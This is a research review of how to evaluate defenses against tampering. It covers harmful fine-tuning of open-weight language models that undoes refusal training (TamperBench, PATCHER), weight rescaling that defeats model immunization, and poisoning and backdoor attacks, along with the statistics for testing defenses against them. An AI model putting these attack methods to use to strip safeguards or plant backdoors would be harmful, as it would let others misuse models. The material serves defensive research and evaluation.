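TamperBench chooses attack settings by searching over them. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each in nine ways. Some attacks fine-tuned all the weights. Others used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Still others altered the model's internal activations. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings.

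They scored the answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 depending on how fully, specifically and convincingly it complies. From each search they kept the highest score among models that had lost at most 10% of their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search can find models that agree to everything but are too damaged to give useful answers.

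The worst case exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses, including TAR, as released by their creators. The result concerns refusals, so it doesn't repeat the test of TAR in biosecurity, but it is strong evidence against the claim that any of the five defenses keeps a published model refusing harmful requests.

The search slightly favors the attacker, because the best of 40 noisy trials tends to look better than a repeat of the same trial would. Hossain and colleagues also measured general ability on only 560 questions, so some attacks near the 10% limit may have been placed on the wrong side of it. Neither effect is likely to explain 21 scores above 0.74.

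A hosted provider can't simply adopt these figures. TamperBench ran several attacks with purely harmful training data, although their inventors designed them to hide a little harmful data among ordinary examples. Purely harmful data is realistic for someone who downloads the model, because nobody screens their data. A hosted provider's customer has to get past its screening, and couldn't choose most of the settings included in the search.

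### A longer simulated attack

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* argues that earlier defenses failed partly because their simulated attacks were too short. A bound supports this. Let T_train be the number of steps in the simulated attack, T_test the number in the real one and η the learning rate. The bound concerns σ, the relative error in the gradient that the defender uses, compared with the gradient that would best prepare the model for the real attack:

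σ ≤ η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)] + terms in η² and higher

M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the attacker's and the defender's losses vary with the weights, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks T_test − T_train and so tightens the bound. The M₋ · T_test part remains even if the two attacks are equally long, because it comes from treating δ as a constant.

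The proof assumes that the simulated and real attackers use the same data and learning rate, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes either.

Long simulations are expensive if the defender needs a new one for every update. The paper's method, PATCHER, therefore uses each simulated attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy for 300 steps on harmful examples and records the change δ. For the next 1,000 steps it trains the original on safe answers to harmful requests, with the loss

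½ · L(θ + δ) + ½ · L(θ)

so that the model learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack added to its weights. Then it simulates a new attack, and it repeats the whole cycle 15 times. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. With a simulated attack of only 50 steps, the defense was weak. It improved quickly up to 300 steps and little after that.

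The standard attack fine-tuned all the weights on 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems. The paper then changed parts of this attack, mostly one at a time. The table gives the share of harmful answers after each attack, averaged over three sets of requests. Where the paper tried several versions of a change, the table shows the one that weakened PATCHER the most.

| What the attacker changes | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
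|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 21% |
| Harmful examples, from a second collection | 56% | 35% |
| Harmful examples, from a third collection | 57% | 48% |
| Ordinary examples, code instead of math | 49% | 36% |
| Ordinary examples, general instructions instead of math | 49% | 43% |
| Larger batches | 37% | 31% |
| Optimizer | 56% | 45% |
| Training objective | 47% | 45% |
| LoRA and a higher learning rate | 74% | 63% |
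| Higher learning rate, all weights trained | 80% | 64% |

PATCHER does better than ordinary safety training in every row, but its advantage falls from 30 points to as little as 2. With one other change of objective, which isn't in the table, the PATCHER model gave harmful answers more often than the ordinary one, 28% compared with 21%. The paper acknowledges that certain learning rates and optimizers remain a weakness and suggests simulating more kinds of attacker.

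A developer who publishes the weights has to plan for the highest figure in the last column, 64%. A hosted provider can ignore the bottom five rows if it fixes the batch size, optimizer, objective, learning rate and choice of weights to train. This rules out the two worst results but doesn't make the provider safe. The customer still chooses the data, and the highest remaining figure is 48%. The provider can also shuffle the customer's examples so that the customer can't choose their order. In the paper's tests, 31% of answers were harmful when the harmful examples came at the end of training, and 22% when they came at the start.

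The size of PATCHER's advantage is less certain than the table suggests, because a language model, Qwen3-Max, decided which answers were harmful. In repeats of the standard test, four other language models rated 13% to 22% of the ordinary model's answers as harmful and 10% to 17% of PATCHER's. PATCHER still did better with every judge, but its advantage was 3 to 6 points instead of 30. A student also labeled 650 answers by hand and agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's harmful ratings, depending on the set of requests. That check doesn't explain why the judges agree fairly well about PATCHER's answers but disagree so much about the ordinary model's.

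### Changing one part of the attack at a time

Model immunization is another name for preparing a model to resist fine-tuning towards a particular harmful ability. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods, mainly on image generators and image classifiers. For the generators, the unwanted ability was imitating a particular artist's style, such as Van Gogh's.

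They measured the remaining protection with a ratio from earlier work. If U is how well a model performs the unwanted task after fine-tuning, the protection is

100 · (U(original) − U(immunized)) / U(original)

If the original model's pictures reach a similarity of 0.65 to the artist's style after fine-tuning and the immunized model's reach 0.52, the protection is 20%. Zero means immunization made no difference, and a negative figure means the immunized model learned the task better than the original did.

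Li, Wang and colleagues also applied every change to the original model, so the ratio compares each immunized model with its undefended counterpart under the same fine-tuning. The table shows their results for two of the methods, IMMA and CLAMP, averaged over five artists. IMMA raises the loss of a simulated fine-tuner, while CLAMP is designed to keep the model from moving towards the harmful task over a long fine-tuning run.

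| What the attacker changes | Protection left, IMMA | Protection left, CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| Random noise in the images | 16.3% | 26.3% |
| Other images in the same style | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| Images altered with the help of the model's gradients | 12.6% | 23.5% |
| Captions that describe the style without naming the artist | 9.1% | 23.6% |
| New images, captions and gradient-based alterations together | 6.2% | 15.5% |
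| Starting weights rescaled so that outputs stay the same | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| Higher learning rate | 3.5% | 9.2% |

The changes mostly helped the attacker with the immunized model. At the higher learning rate, the CLAMP models' average similarity rose by 0.127, while the original models' fell by 0.009. So a general change in how well fine-tuning works doesn't explain the lost protection.

The row on starting weights shows how narrow the protection can be. An attacker can rescale some of the weights so that the effects cancel out and the model's outputs stay exactly the same. Fine-tuning then starts from different weights and follows a different path, and most of the protection disappears. A test that only compares the outputs of the two versions would not detect the change.

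Li, Wang and colleagues found a likely reason why captions without the artist's name avoided IMMA's protection. IMMA was trained on captions that included the name. In the layers that connect text to the picture, its change to the weights amplified that name 58 to 111 times, but other artists' names only 11 to 15 times. Much of the protection was apparently tied to the name.

The third method, MIMA, protects against imitation of several artists at once. Its average protection fell from 20.8% to 8.2% with new captions and to −5.3% with a higher learning rate. The fourth, CONDNUM, slows the training of a new last layer on an image classifier's features. On a set of vehicle photographs, its protection fell from 35.6% to 10.1% when the attacker used another optimizer. The protection was only 6.5% when Li, Wang and colleagues immunized the classifier with synthetic pictures instead of real ones.

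A defender could try to prepare for these changes. Li, Wang and colleagues retrained IMMA with five captions instead of one, but protection against captions without the artist's name was 8.8%, about the same as before. All five captions contained the name, so training on captions without names might have worked better.

Their learning-rate test is harder to dismiss. They immunized models at the same raised rate the attacker would use, somewhat below the one in the table. Average protection was 6.0% for IMMA and 14.7% for CLAMP, compared with 6.8% and 20.6% without this preparation. Protection was poor even though the simulated rate matched the real one, which is hard to explain as overfitting to the simulated attacker, the general problem Li, Wang and colleagues describe. The methods may be weak against fast fine-tuning, or their other settings may need retuning for it. In either case, adding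 more attackers to the simulation might not help.

They also tested CLAMP on three small language models. For one of them, CLAMP's protection against standard harmful fine-tuning was about 80%, but the attack had little effect even without CLAMP. The CLAMP model gave harmful answers to 1.2% of requests, so the unprotected model must have given them to only about 6%. With training requests reworded to suit the protected model, the CLAMP model answered 59.8% of harmful requests, compared with 57.8% for the unprotected model.

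### Raising the attacker's cost

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think practical defenses can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous enough to deter attackers. A defense that a skilled attacker can defeat can still stop most people. On this view, a worst case of 0.74 in TamperBench doesn't settle whether a defense is worth having, because the figure leaves out the resources the attacker needed.

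This is a fair reply, but it is a claim about cost, and a test has to measure cost to support it. The evaluator first fixes a level of harm h and a level of general ability u that would make the tampered model useful to an attacker. The cost of breaking model M is then

C(M) = min cost(a) over all attacks a with harm(a(M)) ≥ h and ability(a(M)) ≥ u

C, the least an attacker needs to succeed, can be measured in computing time, harmful examples or failed attempts. The defense's contribution is C for the defended model minus C for the undefended model, with the same effort spent searching for attacks on both. Since no search covers all attacks, the measured C is an upper limit, and a cleverer attacker may need less.

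Suppose an evaluator tries 40 random combinations of settings on each model, and 20 succeed on the undefended model but only two on the defended one. An attacker who guesses at random would need about two attempts to break the undefended model and 20 to break the defended one. If each attempt costs $5, the defense raises the attacker's cost from $10 to $100. This tenfold increase would deter almost nobody. A defense that forced the attacker to collect 50,000 expert-written examples instead of 50 might deter many more attackers.

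TamperBench reports the average score over its malicious attacks as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker needs. But each score is already the best of 40 trials, so the average mainly reflects how many kinds of attack work on a model. Plotting the best score after one, five, ten and 40 trials would show the search effort more directly.

PATCHER's results give some evidence of how much effort an attack takes. Its protection was strongest when the fine-tuning dataset was small and weakened as the dataset grew, so an attacker who keeps to the standard settings has to find more data. With a fixed dataset, training for longer didn't close the gap between PATCHER and ordinary safety training. But changing the learning rate did more damage than any other change in the table, and it takes an attacker only a few more attempts. Most of the changes that Li, Wang and colleagues tried also take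 only a few more attempts. An estimate of the attacker's effort that allows more data and more steps but keeps the other settings fixed will therefore be too high.

The estimate also depends on whether someone has already broken the model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of public text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models circulate for criminal uses. Once one person has broken a model and shared the result, others only have to download it. An evaluator should report how much effort the first attacker needs and say that it may drop to almost zero for everyone after that. A hosted provider is in a better position, because the tampered model stays on its servers and every new customer has to get past the defense again.

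Developers can also make harmful fine-tuning harder, without simulating an attacker, by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. Anyone who downloads the model then has to supply the missing knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, current work suggests that removing data on a whole scientific field gives fairly durable protection, but that filtering does not durably protect simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Results vary with the implementation, and one attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

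A defense may also hurt honest users, since a model that resists harmful fine-tuning may resist useful fine-tuning as well. Measuring this effect requires an undefended counterpart, just as measuring the protection does. The PATCHER model solved 29.6% of a set of math problems when all its weights were trained, but only 16.6% after LoRA fine-tuning. The lower score can't be attributed to PATCHER, because the model with ordinary safety training solved only 16.0% with the same LoRA settings. The paper nevertheless takes the gap between PATCHER's two scores as a sign that training a model to withstand changes to its weights can make LoRA less useful for honest purposes.

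## Defenses for data that other people will train on

A data owner who publishes unlearnable examples, images altered to spoil any model trained on them, has no say in the training pipeline.

In this setting, the owner poisons the data as a defense against unauthorized trainers. If the poison stops working in an unfamiliar pipeline, the owner loses that protection, whereas the failure of a hostile poison benefits the company that trains the model.

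### Images with little left to learn

Most poisons teach a network something false. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, set out instead to make images that teach it almost nothing. They reasoned that a network learns mostly from images it gets wrong, so they looked for faint noise that makes the right answer easy:

min over θ, min over δ₁, …, δₙ, of the average of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

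Here δᵢ is the noise on image xᵢ, and yᵢ is the image's correct label. No pixel may change by more than 8 steps out of 255, which people can hardly see. The weights θ belong to a source network that the owner trains only to produce the noise. Both minimizations lower the same loss, which gives the "min-min" objective its name. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is as follows:

1. The owner trains the source network for ten batches on the images with their current noise.
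2. The owner adjusts the noise on every image in 20 small steps, each of which lowers the loss for the correct label.
3. The owner repeats both steps until the source network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered images.

A new network that trains on these images can reach a low loss by using the noise as a shortcut, without learning what a frog looks like. Ordinary photographs don't contain the noise, so the network misclassifies most of them. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images classified 19.9% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.8% after training on the originals. Three other architectures reached between 19% and 29%, although the noise was generated with a ResNet-18.

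The owner can also use one noise pattern for a whole class, which lowered accuracy to 16.4%. This takes about 10% of the time of a normal training run, compared with 60% for separate noise on each image. However, the trainer may notice a repeated pattern more easily.

### Publishing before the trainer chooses

Let q(P, D) be the clean accuracy of the model that pipeline P produces from dataset D, and let D̃ be an altered version of the owner's dataset. If the owner knew the pipeline, they could fit the noise to it. In reality they publish first, and this order can only help the trainer:

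max over P, min over D̃, of q(P, D̃) ≤ min over D̃, max over P, of q(P, D̃)

On the left-hand side, the owner sees the pipeline before altering the images, while on the right-hand side the trainer sees the altered images before choosing the pipeline. A test under one standard pipeline estimates the left-hand side for a single P, so the 19.9% is not an upper bound on the accuracy a trainer could reach with a different pipeline.

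### Stronger augmentation and earlier stopping

Training in these experiments already included random shifts, crops, flips and rotations. Huang, Ma and colleagues also tried four stronger kinds of augmentation. CutMix and Mixup combine images, Cutout blanks out a square, and Fast AutoAugment varies properties such as contrast and sharpness.

| Augmentation | Accuracy, separate noise on each image | Accuracy, one pattern per class |
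|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.9% | 16.4% |
| Cutout | 19.3% | 14.6% |
| CutMix | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.7% | 22.9% |
| Mixup | 58.5% | 17.6% |

Mixup nearly tripled the accuracy for separate noise to 58.5%, which is still far below 95%. Class patterns held up much better, but separate owners would have to agree on them. When Huang, Ma and colleagues randomly gave each image one of two patterns for its class, Fast AutoAugment raised accuracy to 56.2%.

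The stopping rule can matter too. Random noise that repeats across a class also spoils a network by the end of training, but a trainer can avoid the damage by stopping at around epoch 15. In the main experiments, the optimized noise worked throughout training. In another test, which added altered ship images from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the network recognized 60% of clean ships early in training before losing that ability. An evaluator who measures only the last epoch would miss this early accuracy.

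### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the trainer changes each image slightly in whatever direction raises the loss, then trains on the result. This works directly against noise that was chosen to lower the loss. The maximum change per pixel is called the radius.

Huang, Ma and colleagues found that adversarial training on their altered images reached about 85% accuracy, which they note is roughly 10 points below ordinary training on clean images. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy when the images are clean, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the noise alone. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) also ran adversarial training on unaltered images with the same radius, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows clean accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the radius in units of 1/255.

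| Radius | Unaltered images | Min-min noise | Adversarial poisons | Robust noise for radius 2 | Robust noise for radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.7% | 13.2% | 22.5% | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| 1 | 93.7% | 22.1% | 92.2% | 22.6% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 71.4% | 90.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 46.2% | 35.8% |
| 4 | 89.5% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 75.1% | 48.2% |

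Under adversarial training at radius 4, the min-min noise lowers accuracy by only 0.9 points compared with the same training on unaltered images, so it no longer protects them. The trainer still ends up 6 points below the 94.7% that ordinary training on unaltered images would have given. The noise causes this 6-point loss for the trainer unless another pipeline avoids it, but only the 0.9-point drop measures the protection left under adversarial training.

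The adversarial poisons in the table come from a method in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). In a face-recognition test, this method cut accuracy for the protected people to 8%, half the figure for min-min noise. But on CIFAR-10, the mildest adversarial training defeated it almost completely, while the min-min noise remained effective. On CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, the mildest adversarial training defeated both.

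The last two columns show noise that Fu and colleagues built for a trainer who uses adversarial training. They added that trainer to the objective:

min over θ, min over δᵘ, max over δᵃ, of the average of L(f_θ(x + δᵘ + δᵃ), y)

The owner chooses δᵘ, with a maximum size of ρᵤ, and the simulated trainer then chooses δᵃ, with a maximum size of ρₐ. The owner needs ρᵤ to be larger than ρₐ. Otherwise the trainer could set δᵃ = −δᵘ and cancel the noise, so the highest loss within the radius could never fall below the loss on the original image. This is hard for the owner to guarantee, because a trainer can choose a larger radius later and larger noise spoils the picture. But the trainer can't increase the radius freely either, because accuracy falls as it grows, and Huang, Ma and colleagues report that adversarial training has trouble converging on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16.

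Fu and colleagues also had to average the objective over random augmentations. Under adversarial training at radius 4, the noise made for that radius allowed 89.4% accuracy without this step and 48.2% with it. Under ordinary training, the version without the step looked better, allowing 18.6% accuracy compared with 27.1%, so an owner who tested only with ordinary training would have picked the version that fails under adversarial training.

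The robust noise also gives little protection in some settings. With a different architecture, DenseNet-121, the noise for radius 4 left accuracy at 81.5%, only 2 points below the accuracy from training on unaltered images.

### When only some of the images are altered

A scraper will usually collect both altered and unaltered images. To find out what the altered images contribute, an evaluator needs to train one model on the full mixture and another on only the unaltered images.

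With min-min noise on 80% of CIFAR-10, ordinary training on the full dataset gave 86.9% accuracy. Training on only the unaltered 20% gave 84.3%, and training on the full dataset without noise gave 95.0%. The altered images therefore added about 2.6 points, compared with the 10.7 they would have added without noise, so the 86.9% accuracy doesn't mean the defense failed.

Adversarial training at radius 4 makes the altered images useful to the trainer, even when they carry the robust noise. Fu and colleagues got 79.4% accuracy from the unaltered 20% alone and 88.1% from the mixture of unaltered and altered images, compared with 89.5% when all the images were clean. The trainer therefore recovered most of the accuracy that the altered images would have added if they had been clean. With noise on every image, the same training had reached only 48.2%, so a few clean images apparently helped the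 network learn from the protected ones. At radius 2, adding the altered images did not improve accuracy.

### Faces, and a trainer who can wait

Large face-recognition systems often use a pre-trained network, or backbone, to turn each face into features, rather than training a new network on the scraped photographs. They identify a new picture by finding the scraped photograph with the nearest features. A trainer can replace the backbone at any time and process the old photographs again.

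Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that altering photographs is not a workable defense, because a person can't change an altered photograph once a company has scraped it. The company can then wait for better backbone models, or obtain the public protection tool and study its output. It needs to succeed only once, because faces change slowly and old photographs remain useful for years. The person also can't check whether the protection works, since the company keeps its model private.

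One study tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter photographs to prevent facial recognition, on photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one person had altered every photograph that a facial recognition company could scrape, and the test photographs were unaltered. With an older backbone called WebFace, the recognition system failed to identify protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. After the backbone was trained further on altered photographs of other people, the system made no more errors on protected people than on the average person.

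Other backbones defeated the tools without any such preparation. The original version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace, the backbone it was designed against. An update in April 2021 raised the error rate to 100% for its new target, Celeb1M, and worked against several other backbones, but failed against MagFace and a model based on OpenAI's CLIP. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against the CLIP-based model.

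The dates weaken these results as evidence that waiting for a newer backbone defeats the protection. MagFace appeared a month before the Fawkes update that failed against it, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The results do show that protection often doesn't carry over to a different backbone, whether or not that backbone is newer. To test the effect of time itself, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered test images to fool several image classifiers from 2015. The alterations also fooled other classifiers of that period but had little effect on much later ones. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the experiment altered test images rather than training data. But the company needs only one future backbone that resists the alterations and is accurate enough to use.

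Updating Fawkes didn't protect people who had already used the original version. When half of a person's photographs had the original protection and half had the update, the error rate for Celeb1M was 6% instead of 100%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that better protection can't restore lost privacy, because the company can always go back to the older photographs.

A company might hesitate to adopt a more resistant model if it is less accurate on ordinary photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore combine two models, using the more accurate one by default and the resistant one only when the match is weak. Fewer than 2% of clean images needed the resistant model. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and far harder to mislead.

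A pre-trained backbone may not always help the trainer resist poisons. *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) found that models built on pre-trained feature extractors can become much more vulnerable to accuracy-lowering poisons when the new data differ drastically from the pre-training data. Poisoning might therefore protect unusual medical scans better than portraits posted online, but that would need a separate test.

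### Artistic style under another fine-tuning script

Someone who wants to imitate an artist can fine-tune an image generator on a few of the artist's pictures. Tools such as Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth alter the pictures to disrupt this process. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested all three tools on 18 pictures by each of 10 artists.

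They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 once on protected pictures and once on unprotected ones, then asked people to choose the better imitation. If people chose the one from protected pictures 50% of the time, the protection had made no difference. Effective protection would bring that figure close to zero.

With Glaze, the figure was 30%, although Hönig and colleagues did not try to get around it. They only replaced the fine-tuning script from Glaze's original evaluation with a common one, which differed mainly in software library, model and hyperparameters.

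The original evaluation implies a figure of at most 10%. Its annotators judged that 6% of imitations from protected art succeeded and 4% of those from unprotected art failed. A consistent judge would prefer the imitation from protected art only if it succeeded or the other one failed, which happens in at most 10% of comparisons. The two studies also used different judges and mostly different artists, so the script may not account for the whole gap. However, in a side-by-side example, the same protected pictures by one artist resisted the original script much better than the new one, which supports the explanation.

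Hönig and colleagues then tried four ways of cleaning the pictures or adapting the procedure. The most effective one used existing software to change only the pictures, before fine-tuning, and brought the median above 40% for all three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists, whom the generator probably knew already, and for contemporary ones. The judges were online workers rather than artists, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might notice differences that other people miss, though potential customers may miss them too.

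These results concern the 2023 and 2024 versions. Updates to Glaze and Mist that came out after the user study didn't stop the methods. Glaze 2.1, released after Hönig and colleagues had informed its developers, was designed to stop them. Even if it works, pictures that artists had already published with an older version still have only the older protection.

### Building for more than one pipeline

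Researchers have since designed protections against a wider range of trainers. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 methods for making images hard to train on, including the style tools, and gives each method one label for the kind of change it can withstand.

| Label | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Not adaptive | 25 |
| Resists changes to the training pipeline | 11 |
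| Resists transformations such as compression or augmentation | 9 |
| Resists purification, which tries to remove the noise | 3 |

The 11 methods in the second row address different changes. Some, such as Fu and colleagues' method, target adversarial training. Others, such as TUE, cover trainers who switch between supervised learning and contrastive learning, in which a network learns from pairs of images without labels. BAIT targets pre-trained backbones, which can weaken ordinary unlearnable examples because the network already has good features before it is trained on the noise. GUE treats the owner and the trainer as players in a game. A label shows which change a method was designed for, but not how much accuracy a trainer would recover or whether the same noise also withstands changes in another row.

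Zhang and colleagues describe compression as a way to make protected images learnable again. Platforms often compress uploaded pictures, so this can happen even when nobody intends to defeat the protection. Some face-protection methods therefore put the signal into parts of the image that compression tends to preserve. The survey gives no accuracy figures in its discussion of these countermeasures, so an evaluator can use it as a reason to include compression but not to estimate how much protection will remain.

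In their assessment, most protections have been tested only against fixed or weakly adaptive opponents, and there is little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks. As with immunized models, preparing for several known training procedures doesn't cover the one an opponent picks afterwards. A fair test would freeze the altered images first, then let people who didn't design the noise choose the training pipelines, including backbones released after the images were frozen.

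### Trainers who keep the defaults

As with published models, one reply is that a defense can deter most people even if a determined opponent can defeat it. Someone who runs a standard recipe on scraped images may never use adversarial training, which would also make their model somewhat less accurate.

The reply is most plausible for bulk scraping. If only a few images in a large collection contain noise, the trainer loses almost nothing by learning little from them and has no reason to change the pipeline, so the owner gets roughly what they wanted. Someone who wants to imitate one artist has a strong reason to try other settings, and the 30% for Glaze suggests that the imitator might get a usable result without doing so. Defaults also change, so a face-recognition company that upgrades its backbone for accuracy may defeat old protection by accident.

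Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how much extra data, computation, adaptation or querying a trainer needs to recover a usable model. Here too, a defense should be judged by the successful change that takes the least effort, and switching to another free script takes very little.

The value of a defense also depends on what the owner would do without it. *My Art My Choice* (2023) presents its tool, which lets artists choose the strength of protection, as an interim measure until regulation matures. That may be reasonable for an artist who has to show work online anyway. But both Hönig and colleagues and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that people who trust the protection may publish pictures they would otherwise have kept private, and those pictures will still be in circulation after the interim period ends.

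## How many runs to make and what to report

The results of a defense test are usually a few percentages, and readers have to judge how much evidence supports each one. To find out how researchers produce these figures, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses by hand. These were the 181 they found from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two published elsewhere that are often used as comparisons.

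According to their introduction, over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their conclusion says that 73% were tested only on these, which is less plausible because most papers used three datasets. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, although the introduction says that such tests almost never happen. We can't tell from the 58% how hard those attackers tried. Only about 5% of the papers reported running time.

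### The same defense on three datasets

In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues ran each defense on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K with the default settings from its official code. On MNIST, the type of trigger made little difference to how well the best defenses worked. On CIFAR-100, the same defenses cut the success rate of simple triggers to 1% or less, but the clean-label attack Narcissus was much harder to stop. The defenses that lowered its success rate the most also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%.

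Metasift, which acts before training, was the only defense that worked on ImageNet-1K. It kept attack success at 1% or less and clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, clean accuracy with Metasift was about 13%, even when the data wasn't poisoned.

Abad and colleagues also measured how much the attack success rate against each defense varied across datasets. Two of the three defenses with the least variation, I-BAU and Trap and Replace, reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K to almost nothing, and the third did not work on that dataset at all. A steady attack success rate is therefore not enough to recommend a defense, and clean accuracy should be reported with it.

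These failures may be partly due to the default settings, which the defenses' authors probably chose for smaller images. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated several defenses. Their results are good evidence that the default settings don't carry over to a new dataset, but weaker evidence that the defenses would fail there after tuning.

### Sampling error

If an attack succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, the standard error of that share is

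√(p(1 − p)/n)

Schwarzschild and colleagues report a success rate of 19.0 ± 3.92% for the convex polytope attack in one of their tests. The 3.92 is the standard error, in percentage points, from 100 trials. A range of one standard error either way misses the true rate about a third of the time. A 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide, and here it runs from about 11% to 27%.

The formula fails when an attack never succeeds, because it then gives an error of zero. Schwarzschild and colleagues set p to 1/2 whenever they see fewer than five successes or failures, which gives a cautious 5 points for 100 trials. A more exact method is to find the true rate at which n trials would all fail just 5% of the time:

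(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 trials, p is 9.5%, so an evaluator who sees no successes can't rule out a true rate that high. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

| Trials | Standard error at a success rate of 19% | Highest plausible rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.4 points | 26% |
| 30 | 7.2 points | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.5 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.9 points | 3.0% |
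| 300 | 2.3 points | 1.0% |

The original feature collision paper used 30 trials per experiment, the original convex polytope paper used 50, and the hidden-trigger backdoor paper used ten on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Geiping and colleagues, gradient matching never beat adversarial training in 20 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

Comparing two rates takes more trials than estimating one, because both rates have sampling error. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In the earlier comparison, the rate was 12% without a defense and 5% with one, over 100 trials each, which gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. The 7-point difference is slightly less than two standard errors, so the defense may have done nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 7-point difference, the evaluator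 would need about 250 trials for each rate.

Few laboratories can do that when every trial requires training a network. Schwarzschild and colleagues compromised on 100 trials, and on only 25 for networks trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet. Witches' Brew succeeded in 32% of those 25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 50%. That is precise enough to show that the attack works, but not to rank it against another attack with a success rate of 44%.

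### Repeat the training, not just the test

A backdoor test can measure a single model precisely because the model can classify thousands of stamped images. If it gives the attacker's answer on 98.5% of 9,000 images, the standard error is only about 0.1 percentage points. That error doesn't include variation between training runs, and another run with the same settings may produce a very different model.

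Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained models on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds for each of four attacks. The attack success rate varied by less than half a percentage point for BadNets, Blended and BPP, but ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% for WaNet. Testing one WaNet model on more images would not have revealed that spread. Across ten runs with BadNets on CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half of them.

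The evaluator should therefore calculate one success rate per training run and base the margin of error on how much those rates differ. If their standard deviation is 10 points, the 95% confidence interval around the average is about 25 points either way with three runs, 12 with five and 7 with 11. It is best to report every run's result as well, because this calculation assumes that the rates are spread fairly evenly around their average, which is often untrue near 0% or 100%, and because a company will deploy a single model and needs to know how bad the worst run was.

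Using too few runs can also make defenses appear to differ when they don't. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) compares backdoor defenses for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. A pilot with three seeds suggested a large, statistically significant gap between defenses on one dataset, but the gap disappeared with six seeds.

A repeat run has to redo every step that involves chance. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), one seed determines which examples are poisoned, the starting weights and the order of the data. In the single-seed runs, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with ten poisoned examples and 100% of the time with 25. One seed isn't enough to tell whether the jump is really that abrupt or the threshold varies from run to run, so the paper followed up with several seeds. Xu and colleagues likewise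 repeat the whole experiment for each seed, from the poisoning to the defense.

Runs that share a component provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Schwarzschild and colleagues draw the network for each trial from a pool of ten pre-trained ones, so 100 trials use each network about ten times, and the formula may understate the error. Tajalli and colleagues had a similar problem with 76 results from only ten attacks. When they calculated their errors by resampling whole attacks instead of single results, two of their averages were no longer distinguishable from zero.

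The evaluator should choose the number of runs before seeing any results. Someone who keeps adding runs until a defense looks good will make it seem better than it is.

### Equal tuning for everyone

Abad and colleagues recommend that every defense in a comparison either keep its default settings or get the same tuning effort. In a test of a single defense, the same rule should apply to the defense, the attack and the undefended counterpart. Tuning effort means the number of settings tried, the number of training runs per setting and the data used to choose among the settings. If the evaluator tries 20 versions of the defense and one version of the attack, a low attack success rate may only reflect the extra tuning the defense received.

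The undefended counterpart has to keep the defended pipeline's settings. If the evaluator chose the learning rate to suit the defense, the undefended network may train poorly with it, which makes the defense seem to reduce accuracy less than it does. To measure how much accuracy a company would lose by adopting the defense, the evaluator can compare the defended network with a second undefended one, whose learning rate is tuned in as many attempts as the defense had.

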